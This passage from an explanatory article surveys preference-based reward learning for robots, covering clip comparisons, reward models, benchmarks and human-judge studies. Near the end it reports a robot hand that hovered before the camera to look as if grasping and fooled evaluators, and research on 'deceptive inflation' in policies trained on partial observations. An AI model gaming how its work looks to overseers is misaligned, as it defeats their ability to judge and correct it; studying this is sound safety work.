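Christiano and colleagues dealt with the constant by normalising the reward model's output to an average of zero. This keeps the rewards in a predictable range for the reinforcement learning algorithm, whatever constant the network learned. But the zero average is also a convention that doesn't come from the evaluator, and in a task where falling ends the episode, it could still make falling too attractive or not attractive enough.

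Making every episode the same length removes this problem, because adding a constant to the reward then changes every policy's return by the same amount and can't change their order. Christiano and colleagues used fixed lengths but gave a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls reveals information about the task, since a policy that receives any positive reward per step will learn to stay up even if the reward model has learned nothing from the comparisons. They replaced the early endings with a penalty for leaving the allowed range, and the reward model had to learn this penalty.

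The leak can be large enough to make an experiment meaningless. In CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, the episode ends when the pole falls. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, a reward model can solve this task by learning only that the reward is positive. In MountainCar, where the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, learning that the reward is negative is enough. The library therefore does not allow training on tasks with variable episode lengths by default. Users can override this, for example when the ending rule is trivial and the behaviour is complex.

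The two reasons may be connected. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests that fixed lengths became common partly because learned rewards performed badly without them. It also describes another remedy, treating an episode as continuing forever after it ends, in a state where every step has a reward of 0. This fixes the reward's zero point, because a clip that runs past the end of an episode contains fewer ordinary steps than other clips, so a constant added to the reward for each ordinary step no longer cancels out when clips are compared.

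The scale of the reward is less of a problem, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest return. Doubling does change the predicted probabilities, so the evaluator's answers carry some information about scale, but that information reflects how consistently the evaluator chooses as well as how much better one clip is. Christiano and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the rewards at 1 in the robot tasks. Fixing the scale mattered because their algorithm also gave a small bonus for varied actions, and the effect of that bonus depends on the size of the rewards.

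### Why ask for comparisons, and why between clips

Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially for robot movement. This is an advantage of comparisons, even though a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit and a score from 1 to 10 could convey more.

Comparisons also worked better when consistency wasn't an issue. In one experiment, a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, training the reward model to predict that number worked much worse than training it on comparisons, probably because rewards vary widely in size and a few very large values can dominate the training. With comparisons, the reward model only has to get the order and the rough size of the difference right. In Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign,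 neither method was consistently better.

Single frames are quicker to look at than clips but contain much less information about movement, so using them in the robot tasks would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per question but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, evaluators spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true, which were one to two seconds long.

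The best clip length probably depends on the behaviour. A clip of 1.5 seconds can show a whole hop but may miss a limp. A longer clip would show the limp but might also contain both good and bad moments, which makes it harder to choose between clips and leaves the reward model with more steps to divide the credit among.

Christiano and colleagues also removed the standard rewards' penalties for large motor torques, because evaluators can't see torque in a clip. Someone who wants a robot to save energy would have to display its energy use beside the clip or add a hand-written energy term to the reward.

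### Choosing which clips to show

Many possible questions would teach the reward model almost nothing. If the model already predicts with 99% confidence that the evaluator will prefer walking to lying on the floor, asking them to compare the two wastes a few seconds of the evaluator's time.

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models to choose which pairs of clips to show the evaluator. They trained each model on its own random sample of the evaluator's answers, drawn with replacement. The models' predictions tended to be similar for behaviour that the answers covered well and to differ elsewhere. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the evaluator those on which the predictions varied most. It normalised the three models' scores and averaged them to produce the reward for the policy.

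These invented predictions illustrate the choice:

| Pair of clips | Probability that clip 1 wins, from each model | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Walking against lying still | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Two similar walks | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.0001 |
| A fast shuffle against a slow stride | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.11 |

The program would select the shuffle and the stride for comparison. An alternative, entropy sampling, picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. It would also pick the two similar walks, even though the models all predict near-even odds for them and the evaluator might find it hard to choose.

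In some of the 2017 tasks, choosing questions by how much the models disagreed produced a worse policy than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation. Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer is expected to improve the policy most, but that would require working out how the policy would change after each possible answer. Disagreement shows only that the answer is uncertain. For example, the models may disagree strongly about two ways of lying on the floor, but the answer will be of little use to a robot that has learned to stand.

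Later evidence is also mixed. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random questions for a simulated four-legged robot, but made no difference on two simpler tasks, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. This suggests that careful selection helps mainly when the robot can do many different things and a random pair is unlikely to be informative.

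### Reusing old experience

The 2017 algorithm updates the policy using only the latest behaviour and then discards it, which wastes much of the robot's practice. Off-policy algorithms store every step in memory and learn from it many times. They need much less simulation, but they rely on stored rewards staying correct, and those rewards become outdated as the reward model changes. A lunge that scored 0.8 early in training may score −0.3 after another hundred answers, and a policy that learns from both values is trained on contradictory rewards.

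PEBBLE solves this by relabelling. Whenever the reward model changes, the program uses it to recompute the reward for every stored step. This requires no new simulation or answers. Relabelling improved performance considerably on the four-legged robot.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also changed the start of training. A new policy twitches at random, and an evaluator can hardly say which of two twitches is the better walk. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration without any human input, in which the reward at each step is

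$$r = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

where s is the current state and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. The reward is high when the robot is in a situation unlike its earlier ones, so the robot learns to move in varied ways. After 10,000 steps of this, the first clips show behaviour that is worth comparing. Exploration brought a further gain on top of relabelling, and with both changes the researchers taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 method had used 900.

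### Weighting the moments of a clip

The Bradley-Terry formula gives every step of a clip equal weight. But one stumble can decide an evaluator's choice, even if the rest of the clip is excellent. The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues, whose rewards already take earlier steps into account, therefore multiplies each reward by an importance weight w that depends on the whole clip:

$$P(\text{clip 1}) = \frac{e^{\sum_t w_t^1 \hat r_t^1}}{e^{\sum_t w_t^1 \hat r_t^1} + e^{\sum_t w_t^2 \hat r_t^2}}$$

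The weights in each clip add up to 1, and the network learns them from the same comparisons as the rewards.

Suppose clip 1 has rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −2, with a stumble at the last step, and clip 2 has a reward of 0.2 at each of its four steps. The standard formula gives totals of 1 and 0.8, so clip 1 wins with probability 0.55. If the network has learned to give the stumble a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, clip 1 scores 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1. Clip 2 scores 0.2 whatever its weights are, because they sum to 1. The probability that clip 1 wins drops to 0.21.

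The weights are used only to explain the answers, and the policy trains on each step's reward without its weight. The reinforcement learning algorithm also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) points out that this assumption is inconsistent with a reward model that uses history. The method can still work in practice, as the double backflip showed, but the usual theory of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that it will.

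### Learning without a separate reward model

A typical system trains up to four networks: a reward model, one or two networks that estimate future return, and the policy. Errors in the reward model pass into the estimates of return and from there into the policy. Hejna and Sadigh removed the reward model by using a relationship that reinforcement learning already relies on. Many algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state s′. Rearranging gives the reward:

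$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

If an action has a Q-value of 10, the next state has a value of 9.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the reward must be 10 − 0.99 × 9.5 = 0.595. Inverse Preference Learning puts this difference between the Q-value and the discounted next-state value into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r̂. The comparisons then train the Q-function directly, so the algorithm needs no separate reward network.

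Adding the undetermined constant c to every reward raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ), or 100c with γ = 0.99, without changing the loss. The algorithm keeps pushing Q-values up as the policy improves, so they could rise forever. Hejna and Sadigh therefore added a penalty on the squares of the implied rewards, which keeps the rewards near zero and makes the solution unique.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, went further and removed reinforcement learning as well. Their method assumes that evaluators judge how good the robot's decisions were, instead of adding up rewards. The measure of a decision is its advantage, which is the return expected after the action minus the return expected from acting optimally in that state. In a standard version of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness in the policy, the best policy π* and its advantage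 A* are linked by

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where α sets how much the randomness counts. A clip's score can therefore come straight from the policy. It is the sum, over the steps of the clip, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy would have taken the same action, multiplied by α and discounted. The Bradley-Terry formula then compares the two scores as before.

Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting, and the policy would have taken the two actions in clip 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip 2 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.2 and 0.02, so the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1 is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02) = 0.91. The procedure is like training a classifier. If the evaluator prefers clip 2 instead, training makes the actions in clip 2 more likely and those in clip 1 less likely.

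This also determines the constant, because adding the same amount to every log-probability would multiply every probability by the same factor, and the probabilities of all possible actions would no longer add up to 1.

The simpler method trained 1.6 times as fast from camera images as a comparable method with a reward model, and its networks had less than a quarter as many parameters. It has several costs:

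- With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some of them favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues countered this by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.
- The method needs many comparisons per clip to work at its best. When only 100 or 500 human answers were available, the researchers first trained another network to predict which of two whole clips a person would choose, and used it to label many more pairs.
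- The researchers tested it only on recorded behaviour. A reward model can score new attempts for as long as the simulator runs, whereas this method has nothing to score them with. They suggest a version that collects new human answers during training, but didn't build one.

The last drawback matters a lot for simulated robots, because new attempts are easy to generate. Dropping the reward model makes more sense when recordings of the robot's behaviour already exist and further practice is expensive or dangerous.

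### Methods in 2025 and 2026

The simple reward model of 2017, which scores one step at a time, is still in common use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls it the standard architecture and builds its own method, PREC, on it. PREC is designed for a robot with many users who want different things and each give only a little unreliable feedback, a case the original algorithm did not account for. It learns a set of rewards meant to represent the range of what those users want. The experiments used Hopper and three similar robots, with programs in place of users. Each program weighted several features of the movement in its own way, was designed to make mistakes, and labelled behaviour as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.

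Other recent work changes the question the evaluator answers. If one clip shows a faster walk and the other a steadier one, a single choice mixes speed with steadiness, and the reward model needs many more answers to separate them. *MAPL* (2026) instead collects preferences on several objectives. It describes preference-based learning for legged robots as relatively unexplored, because walking well means satisfying many objectives at once. It also discusses LAPP and DAPPER, which automate the feedback for legged robots. LAPP learned faster and performed better overall, and DAPPER uses a vision-language model and chooses its questions to reduce labelling effort.

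*PAWS* (2026) changes the learning algorithm to weight clips by their advantage, and tests the change on simulated arms and walking robots. "Preference-conditioned" control is a different method, in which a user sets the relative weights of rewards that someone has already written. Examples are *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

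## How well does learning from comparisons work?

A simulated robot can learn standard tasks from several hundred comparisons almost as well as from the true reward. Robots have also used comparisons to learn a few behaviours that had no benchmark reward, including backflips and an acrobatic drone manoeuvre. The evidence for these is weaker, because the researchers usually gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by eye. Most larger experiments use synthetic labels, which a program generates from a known reward, so they can't test whether comparisons work for aims that nobody has managed to write as a formula.

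### Eight tasks with a hidden reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues began with eight MuJoCo tasks that already had reward functions. They hid these rewards from the robot and used them only to score the trained policy. Five tasks involved locomotion: Hopper, a two-legged Walker, a Swimmer, a Half-Cheetah and a four-legged Ant. In the other three, an arm had to reach a target, a cart had to balance a pendulum, and a cart had to balance two linked pendulums.

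For each task, the researchers trained a policy on 700 human comparisons, which take an evaluator between 35 minutes and an hour. They also trained policies on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. For reference, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. For example, Hopper gets no reward for the crouch itself, but a reward model might score it well because a leap often follows.

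Human answers were usually a little less useful than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, a human answer was worth between half and one synthetic answer.

The human results come from a single run per task, while the other curves average five runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so the gap between human and synthetic labels on any one task is uncertain. The general finding is more reliable because it holds across eight tasks. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm answered the questions for six of the tasks. One of the researchers answered them for the other two, the arm and Half-Cheetah, because time was short.

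The contractors were also told what counted as good behaviour. For Hopper, they were to look first at whether the robot moved to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. For the arm, they were to rate a clip that spent some time near the target and some time far from it below one that stayed at a middling distance throughout. The experiment therefore shows that people can pass on a known rule through comparisons. It is weaker evidence that comparisons work for aims such as grace, for which nobody could have written such instructions.

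### Why human answers won on Ant

Ant was the exception. The policy trained on human answers clearly outperformed those trained on synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the instructions, which told evaluators to judge the robot first on whether it was standing upright, then on the height of its centre, and then on speed. This gave the robot a useful first goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful.

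This result is a success for human feedback, but it doesn't show that people conveyed a sense of good movement that resists a formula, because the advantage apparently came from a sentence a researcher had written down. A designer who had noticed the same thing could have tried a larger upright bonus in the hand-written reward. Luck may also have contributed, since only one run used human feedback.

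Something similar happened in Enduro, one of seven Atari games in the same study. An untrained policy driving at random seldom overtakes another car, so the game's score gives little guidance at first. Evaluators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their comparisons scored higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

On most of the other games, human answers did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers list as possible causes mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and contractors answering in bursts, which concentrated the answers on a narrow range of behaviour.

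### Backflips and one-legged running

Christiano and colleagues then used the same settings for behaviours that had no benchmark reward. Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also given in under an hour. According to OpenAI, the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while the evaluator worked.

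Writing the backflip reward by hand took two hours. The comparisons took less than half as long, and the researchers considered the resulting flip more elegant. But this was one attempt at each method, and the researchers gave the feedback and judged both results themselves. A policy trained to satisfy one person's taste will probably look better to that person. That is partly the point of the method, but other viewers might not agree. The videos do show that Hopper can flip and land on its foot.

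To teach Hopper the double backflip, Kim and colleagues began with a period of free exploration, as in PEBBLE, and then gave three rounds of 100 answers, one round after every 10,000 time steps. They also published a video of a triple backflip. This result is more convincing than a claim about style because the number of turns is easy to check. But like the 2017 team, they provided the feedback themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how an evaluator unfamiliar with the method would do.

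### One video and 350 ratings

Comparisons aren't necessarily the best use of an evaluator's time. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) taught Hopper a backflip using ratings instead. The evaluator saw a 0.3-second piece of a demonstration video beside the matching piece of the robot's attempt and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions became the reward.

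The researchers gave this method and the 2017 comparison method 350 human answers each, 200 about random behaviour and 150 during training. They then counted the flips in an 8-second episode and scored the behaviour with the hand-written backflip reward from 2017:

| Training method | Human answers | Hand-written backflip score | Flips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the hand-written reward | 0 | 19,860 | 2 |
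| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Video and ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

The video and ratings gave twice as many flips as the comparisons, but the difference was only one flip. Gandhi and colleagues report only the best score for each method, with no spread across runs. The score also favours their method somewhat, because the demonstration video showed a policy trained on the same hand-written reward, so a robot that copies the video well will tend to score well.

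The table gives another reason to distrust the formula. Two of the policies did two flips each, but one scored almost six times as high as the other.

The same number of answers can carry different amounts of information. A rating can convey more than a choice, and the video shows what a flip looks like, which the evaluator in the comparison method had to convey one choice at a time. Later algorithms also use comparisons much more efficiently, and PEBBLE needed only 50 for a backflip. The 2019 result is therefore a good argument for using a video when one exists, but it doesn't establish how many comparisons a backflip needs.

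In another test, the demonstration was a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. Hopper, which has one leg and no arms, learned to flip from this video and 365 ratings. Tracking a recording pose by pose would require someone to match human joints to robot joints. The evaluator instead rated how alike the two movements looked.

### Acrobatic drones

The most ambitious recent test left legged robots behind. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward for this was roughly

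$$r = 0.5\,v_{\text{loop}} - 3\,d - \text{penalties for jerky commands}$$

where v_loop is the speed around a target circle, up to a cap, and d is the drone's distance from the plane of that circle.

Their method changes how the program predicts an evaluator's choice. It trains five reward models and uses the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty. If μ is a clip's average total and σ is the uncertainty in that total, the predicted probability is

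$$P(\text{clip 1}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns the number into a probability using the normal distribution, the bell curve. Suppose the average totals are 2 and 1. If each has an uncertainty of 0.5, the fraction is 1.41 and the probability is 0.92. If each has an uncertainty of 2, the fraction is 0.35 and the probability drops to 0.64. The Bradley-Terry formula would give 0.73 in both cases, however much the models disagreed.

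The policy also receives a bonus where the five models' predictions differ, which encourages it to try behaviour that the evaluator hasn't yet judged. Before each update, the program resets the model that did worst at predicting the latest answers.

Merk and colleagues first tested the method with 1,000 synthetic labels based on the hand-written reward. These are the average scores from three runs, with the standard deviation across runs:

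| Training method | Score | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 100% |
| New method | 382 ± 81 | 88.4% |
| Earlier comparison method | 239 ± 158 | 55.2% |

The large gap between 88.4% and 55.2% could still be luck, since results varied so much across three runs. Even direct training on the hand-written reward gave erratic results, because a drone that hasn't yet learned to loop often gets stuck after half a flip. Among the individual changes, adding the bonus for disagreement to the new probability formula lowered the average from 281 to 154, and then adding the resets raised it to 382.

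The evidence is more reliable on a simpler task, a two-legged walker, because the runs varied much less. The new method reached 88% of the score from training on the true reward, compared with 77% for the earlier method.

These scores come from the best point in each training run, which the researchers could identify only because they had the hand-written reward. With human feedback, the evaluator had to pick the best version of the policy.

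### How often the drone reward matched a person's choices

Merk and colleagues then replaced the program with a person, who compared 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and gave usable answers for 1,000. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. For each usable answer, the researchers checked which clip had the higher total under the hand-written reward:

| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person called a tie |
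|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward higher for clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Hand-written reward higher for clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Leaving out the 76 ties, the person and the formula agreed on 323 + 238 = 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. Random guessing would give about 50%. The person had also designed the hand-written reward, so unfamiliarity with the intended manoeuvre can't explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that viewers judge qualities such as smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to express as a score for each time step.

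That probably explains part of it, but the figure may make the formula look worse than it is. The program chose many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, so the sample probably contained more close calls than a random one would. People may well contradict themselves on close calls, and the study doesn't report how often the person would give the same answer to the same pair twice. The person also chose clip 1 519 times, compared with 490 for the formula, so a slight bias toward one side may have contributed.

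Some of the disagreement may reflect an advantage of the formula, because it penalises jerky motor commands, which a viewer can't see directly. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that people can judge the shape of a flight path but not quantities such as energy use, and that the camera angle affects their judgments.

The policy trained on human answers flew loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The policies trained by the other methods did too, including the one that had reached only 55.2% in simulation. The flights therefore show that policies learned from comparisons can work outside the simulator, but not that human answers produce better flying.

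The researchers also trained a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, without writing a reward for it or changing any settings, and flew it on the real drone. This shows more clearly what comparisons are for. As with Hopper's backflip, it is easy to see that the drone did the manoeuvre, in this case from its flight path. The study had only one evaluator, so we don't know whether the looping or the figure of eight looks good to other people.

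### What synthetic labels leave out

Researchers who want to compare many algorithms can seldom afford human answers for every run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark that uses simulated evaluators instead. It has two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm, each with a known reward. Since a perfect evaluator would be unrealistic, the benchmark also includes several imperfect ones:

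- One chooses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- One calls a tie when the two totals are close.
- One skips the question when both clips are poor.
- One pays more attention to the end of a clip, so that a step ten steps before the end counts for only 0.35 of its value.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 algorithm, with ten runs for each setting. Both did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the evaluators that could give wrong answers. On the four-legged walking task, an evaluator that called ties or skipped questions was more useful than one that always chose the clip with the higher total reward. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips may therefore hurt learning more than it helps.

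Synthetic labels are useful for testing whether an algorithm can recover a reward from comparisons and train a policy on it. A program answers instantly and treats every algorithm the same way, and the known reward provides an exact score. These tests don't show whether people's choices reflect what they want, or whether the reward model has the information it would need to predict those choices.

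All the simulated evaluators in B-Pref start from the same known reward, and their errors are departures from it. They don't simulate a person who dislikes a gait for a reason the formula doesn't measure, or who starts to care about something new after seeing more clips. The benchmark can't include a graceful walk, because there is no known reward to generate the answers or score the result.

This limitation can change which algorithm appears best. Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on synthetic labels and on their own answers to the same comparisons. The policies learned from fixed recordings of robot behaviour. The table gives average scores over four maze tasks and four walking or hopping tasks, on a scale where 100 is expert performance:

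| Reward model | Mazes, synthetic labels | Mazes, human answers | Walking and hopping, synthetic labels | Walking and hopping, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 26 | 20 | 80 | 62 |
| Older type of network with memory | 39 | 24 | 86 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 | 49 | 80 | 84 |

On the walking and hopping tasks, tests with synthetic labels alone would have favored the older network with memory and shown almost no difference between the other two models. With human answers, Preference Transformer did much better than the others. The exact margins are uncertain because the Hopper scores varied widely between runs, but both other models did worse with human answers in both groups of tasks.

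Kim and colleagues found that the program's choices often differed from those of the human evaluators. In one maze example, the program chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, while the person chose the other because the robot in the first clip had flipped over. The true reward covered only reaching the goal. The person's judgment was plainly better here, since a robot on its back is unlikely to get any further.

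However, the scores still come from the original rewards, which for the hopper and walker cover speed, effort and staying up. Kim and colleagues told evaluators to mark down a hopper that landed unsteadily and a walker that slipped or used only one leg. A policy that follows these instructions could therefore move better but score lower.

For the mazes, the researchers also compared the trained policies directly, without knowing which reward model had produced each one. They preferred the behaviour from Preference Transformer to that from either alternative. This comparison does not rely on the original reward, but the judges were again the people who had developed the method.

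### Studies of gait and style with human judges

Human judgments of style are still uncommon in this research. *MAPL* notes that some recent work replaces human evaluators with pretrained models. Besides Sadikoglu and colleagues' work on trotting, at least three studies from 2025 and 2026 had people judge a robot's movement as part of preference-based learning: the drone study and two studies of four-legged robots.

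*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) aims to spare evaluators from comparing pairs of clips that are too hard to tell apart. It trains a new policy from scratch after each update to the reward model, so that the clips show more varied behaviour. It also learns to predict which pairs a person could decide between. The target behaviour in the main tests was a particular body height and tilt.

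In a preliminary test, five people watched a reference video of the target posture and chose which of two other videos was closer to it, for 105 pairs. They answered "can't decide" around 60% of the time when the two were about equally close, but could always decide when the difference was large. Kadokawa and colleagues used these results to set up a simulated evaluator, which answered the questions in the main experiments.

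Having people answer every comparison was considered impractical. Each human answer took about 7 seconds, and some runs used as many as 2,000 comparisons, which would have taken a person almost four hours. The human test gives a realistic picture of when people can see a difference in posture. But the participants had a reference video and two named features to compare, so they were not judging by their own taste in walking.

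*Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) covers a task where the user's taste matters. The user describes how a four-legged robot should walk, such as "playful" or "nervous". A language model suggests four versions of the walk, and the user watches and ranks them. Each version is a set of five numbers in an existing reward, covering speed, body tilt and the choice between three gaits. The program then finds the five numbers that best explain the ranking. The robot already has a policy that takes these numbers as input, so it can change its walk without further training.

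Five people tried this with two behaviours each. They then rated the final results of several methods from 1 to 7 for how well they matched what they had wanted:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Language model's suggestions, then ranking | 5.5 |
| Random suggestions, then ranking | 4.0 |
| Language model alone | 3.9 |
| Language model with spoken or written corrections | 4.2 |

Participants preferred the combined method to the alternatives 77% of the time. In a separate study, 11 people watched videos of five emotions, such as "happy" and "scared", and preferred the combined method 76% of the time. The comparison with random suggestions is useful because both methods used the same number of rankings. The program learns little about the walk a person wants from four rankings of unsuitable walks, so the quality of the clips matters as well as the number of rankings.

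Five people is a small group, but they were users with their own aims, and they judged whether the robot had met those aims. Neither the drone study nor the 2017 backflip was tested this way. However, Clark and colleagues made the learning problem much easier by searching over only five numbers in a reward that someone had already written. If a user disliked how heavily the robot put its feet down, ranking more videos might not help, because none of the five numbers controls that directly.

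## Do people's choices between clips reveal what they want?

People's choices between clips are evidence of what they want, but other things influence those choices too. Evaluators see only what the camera shows and often follow written instructions. They may judge how well the robot acted in its situation, whereas the standard method assumes that they add up how good each moment was. Different evaluators may also want different things.

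### What the camera doesn't show

In 2017, OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object on video. Some evaluators were fooled and approved of the behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

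Motor torque doesn't show on video, so Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalties for it. Their reward model received the motor commands as input, so it could in principle have learned to penalise high torque. But it would have learned this from people's choices only where high torque also made the motion look worse.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens in general when evaluators see only part of the situation. They assume that an evaluator looks at a video o, forms a belief B(s | o) about which events s produced it, and values the clip at its average return under that belief:

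$$G_{\text{looks}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here G(s) is the true return of the events. If the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these values, a reward model trained on enough of those choices learns how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator, and the policy maximises how good it looks.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. A hand that tries to grasp the object succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise visibly drops it. The evaluator takes any video of a hand covering the object to show a grasp. With these invented numbers, the two policies compare as follows:

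| Policy | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| Hover in front of the object | 0 | 10 |

Training on the evaluator's choices therefore favours hovering. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the policy that is actually best because the evaluator overestimates it more. The term doesn't imply that the policy intends to deceive anyone.

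With a sceptical evaluator, the hand might keep stopping to turn the object towards the camera, and so complete fewer grasps. The researchers use the term overjustification when a policy gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. They prove that if the same events always produce the same video, any policy that is best according to the evaluator's choices but not truly best must have at least one of these faults. These faults are judged against a policy that is truly best but that the choices don't rank first.

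One remedy, proposed by Lang and Forré (2025) in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, is to treat feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. If the evaluator mistakenly believes the hand is holding the ball, a program with a model of that belief can treat the approval as approval of grasping.

Lang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in four small simulated cases of installing software, with a program as the evaluator. The standard method did not find the best policy in any of them. A method that was given the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

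Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to recover the reward, because comparisons can't distinguish two events that always look the same. Suppose the evaluator sees a covered object, thinks a grasp and a hover are equally likely, and values the clip at 5. The reward could be 10 for grasping and 0 for hovering, or the reverse. The white lines avoided this problem by making grasping and hovering look different.

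The later cases of misleading behaviour that Lang and Forré list come from language models and small simulated worlds, and most used programs as evaluators. *RLHS* (2025), however, studied 200 people using chat assistants. For an assistant trained on ordinary feedback, users' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with its actual usefulness, and users were less satisfied in hindsight. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback was significantly more useful. In the robot task, the equivalent might be to show the evaluator what happens when the hand moves away, since a grasped object would move with it.

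### What the contractors were judging

The written rule that contractors used to compare Hopper clips in 2017 put movement to the right first and then height. It was almost a program, lacking only a number for how close two clips must be to count as tied.

Following such a rule carefully can produce answers that no reward fits. Suppose a contractor treats any difference in distance below 15 centimetres as a tie, and sees these three invented clips:

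| Clip | Movement to the right | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 1.3 m |
| B | 1.1 m | 1.2 m |
| C | 1.2 m | 1.1 m |

A beats B on height, and B beats C on height. But C beats A on distance, because the 20-centimetre difference between them is too large to count as a tie. No reward can give A a higher total than B, B a higher total than C, and C a higher total than A. Some choices may therefore look inconsistent because of the instructions, even when the evaluator makes no mistakes.

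Christiano and colleagues also told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip. Under this rule, a hopper that is about to fall when the clip ends isn't marked down for it. In the pendulum task, contractors were told to prefer a pendulum that was visibly still up to one that had gone off the side of the screen, so a policy couldn't do well by moving out of view.

A designer can write only a partial rule for a graceful walk, and the comparisons will miss whatever the rule leaves out. A contractor following the Hopper rule has to choose a hopper that lurches forward over one that moves neatly but clearly more slowly. Instructions can therefore reintroduce the reward specification gap into a method meant to avoid it. The backflip didn't have this problem because the researchers who wanted it also judged the clips.

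Researchers who study natural movement often give evaluators criteria. A questionnaire in *InterControl* (2023) explains that natural animation has reasonable limb speeds and feet that neither float nor slide. In *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, an expert checked 10% of each batch of answers, and annotators had to redo the batch unless more than 90% of those answers matched the expert's. This check makes answers more consistent but also pulls them towards one expert's standard.

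A simpler question can work too. *PhyMotion* (2026) asked people which of two generated videos showed motion "more like a real human action", and pairs of annotators agreed 96.9% of the time on average. People evidently share a standard for human movement, but everyone has seen people move, and generated videos can contain obvious errors that make the choice easier. Agreement may be lower when people judge a one-legged robot or compare two competent gaits.

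### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The standard method assumes that evaluators prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

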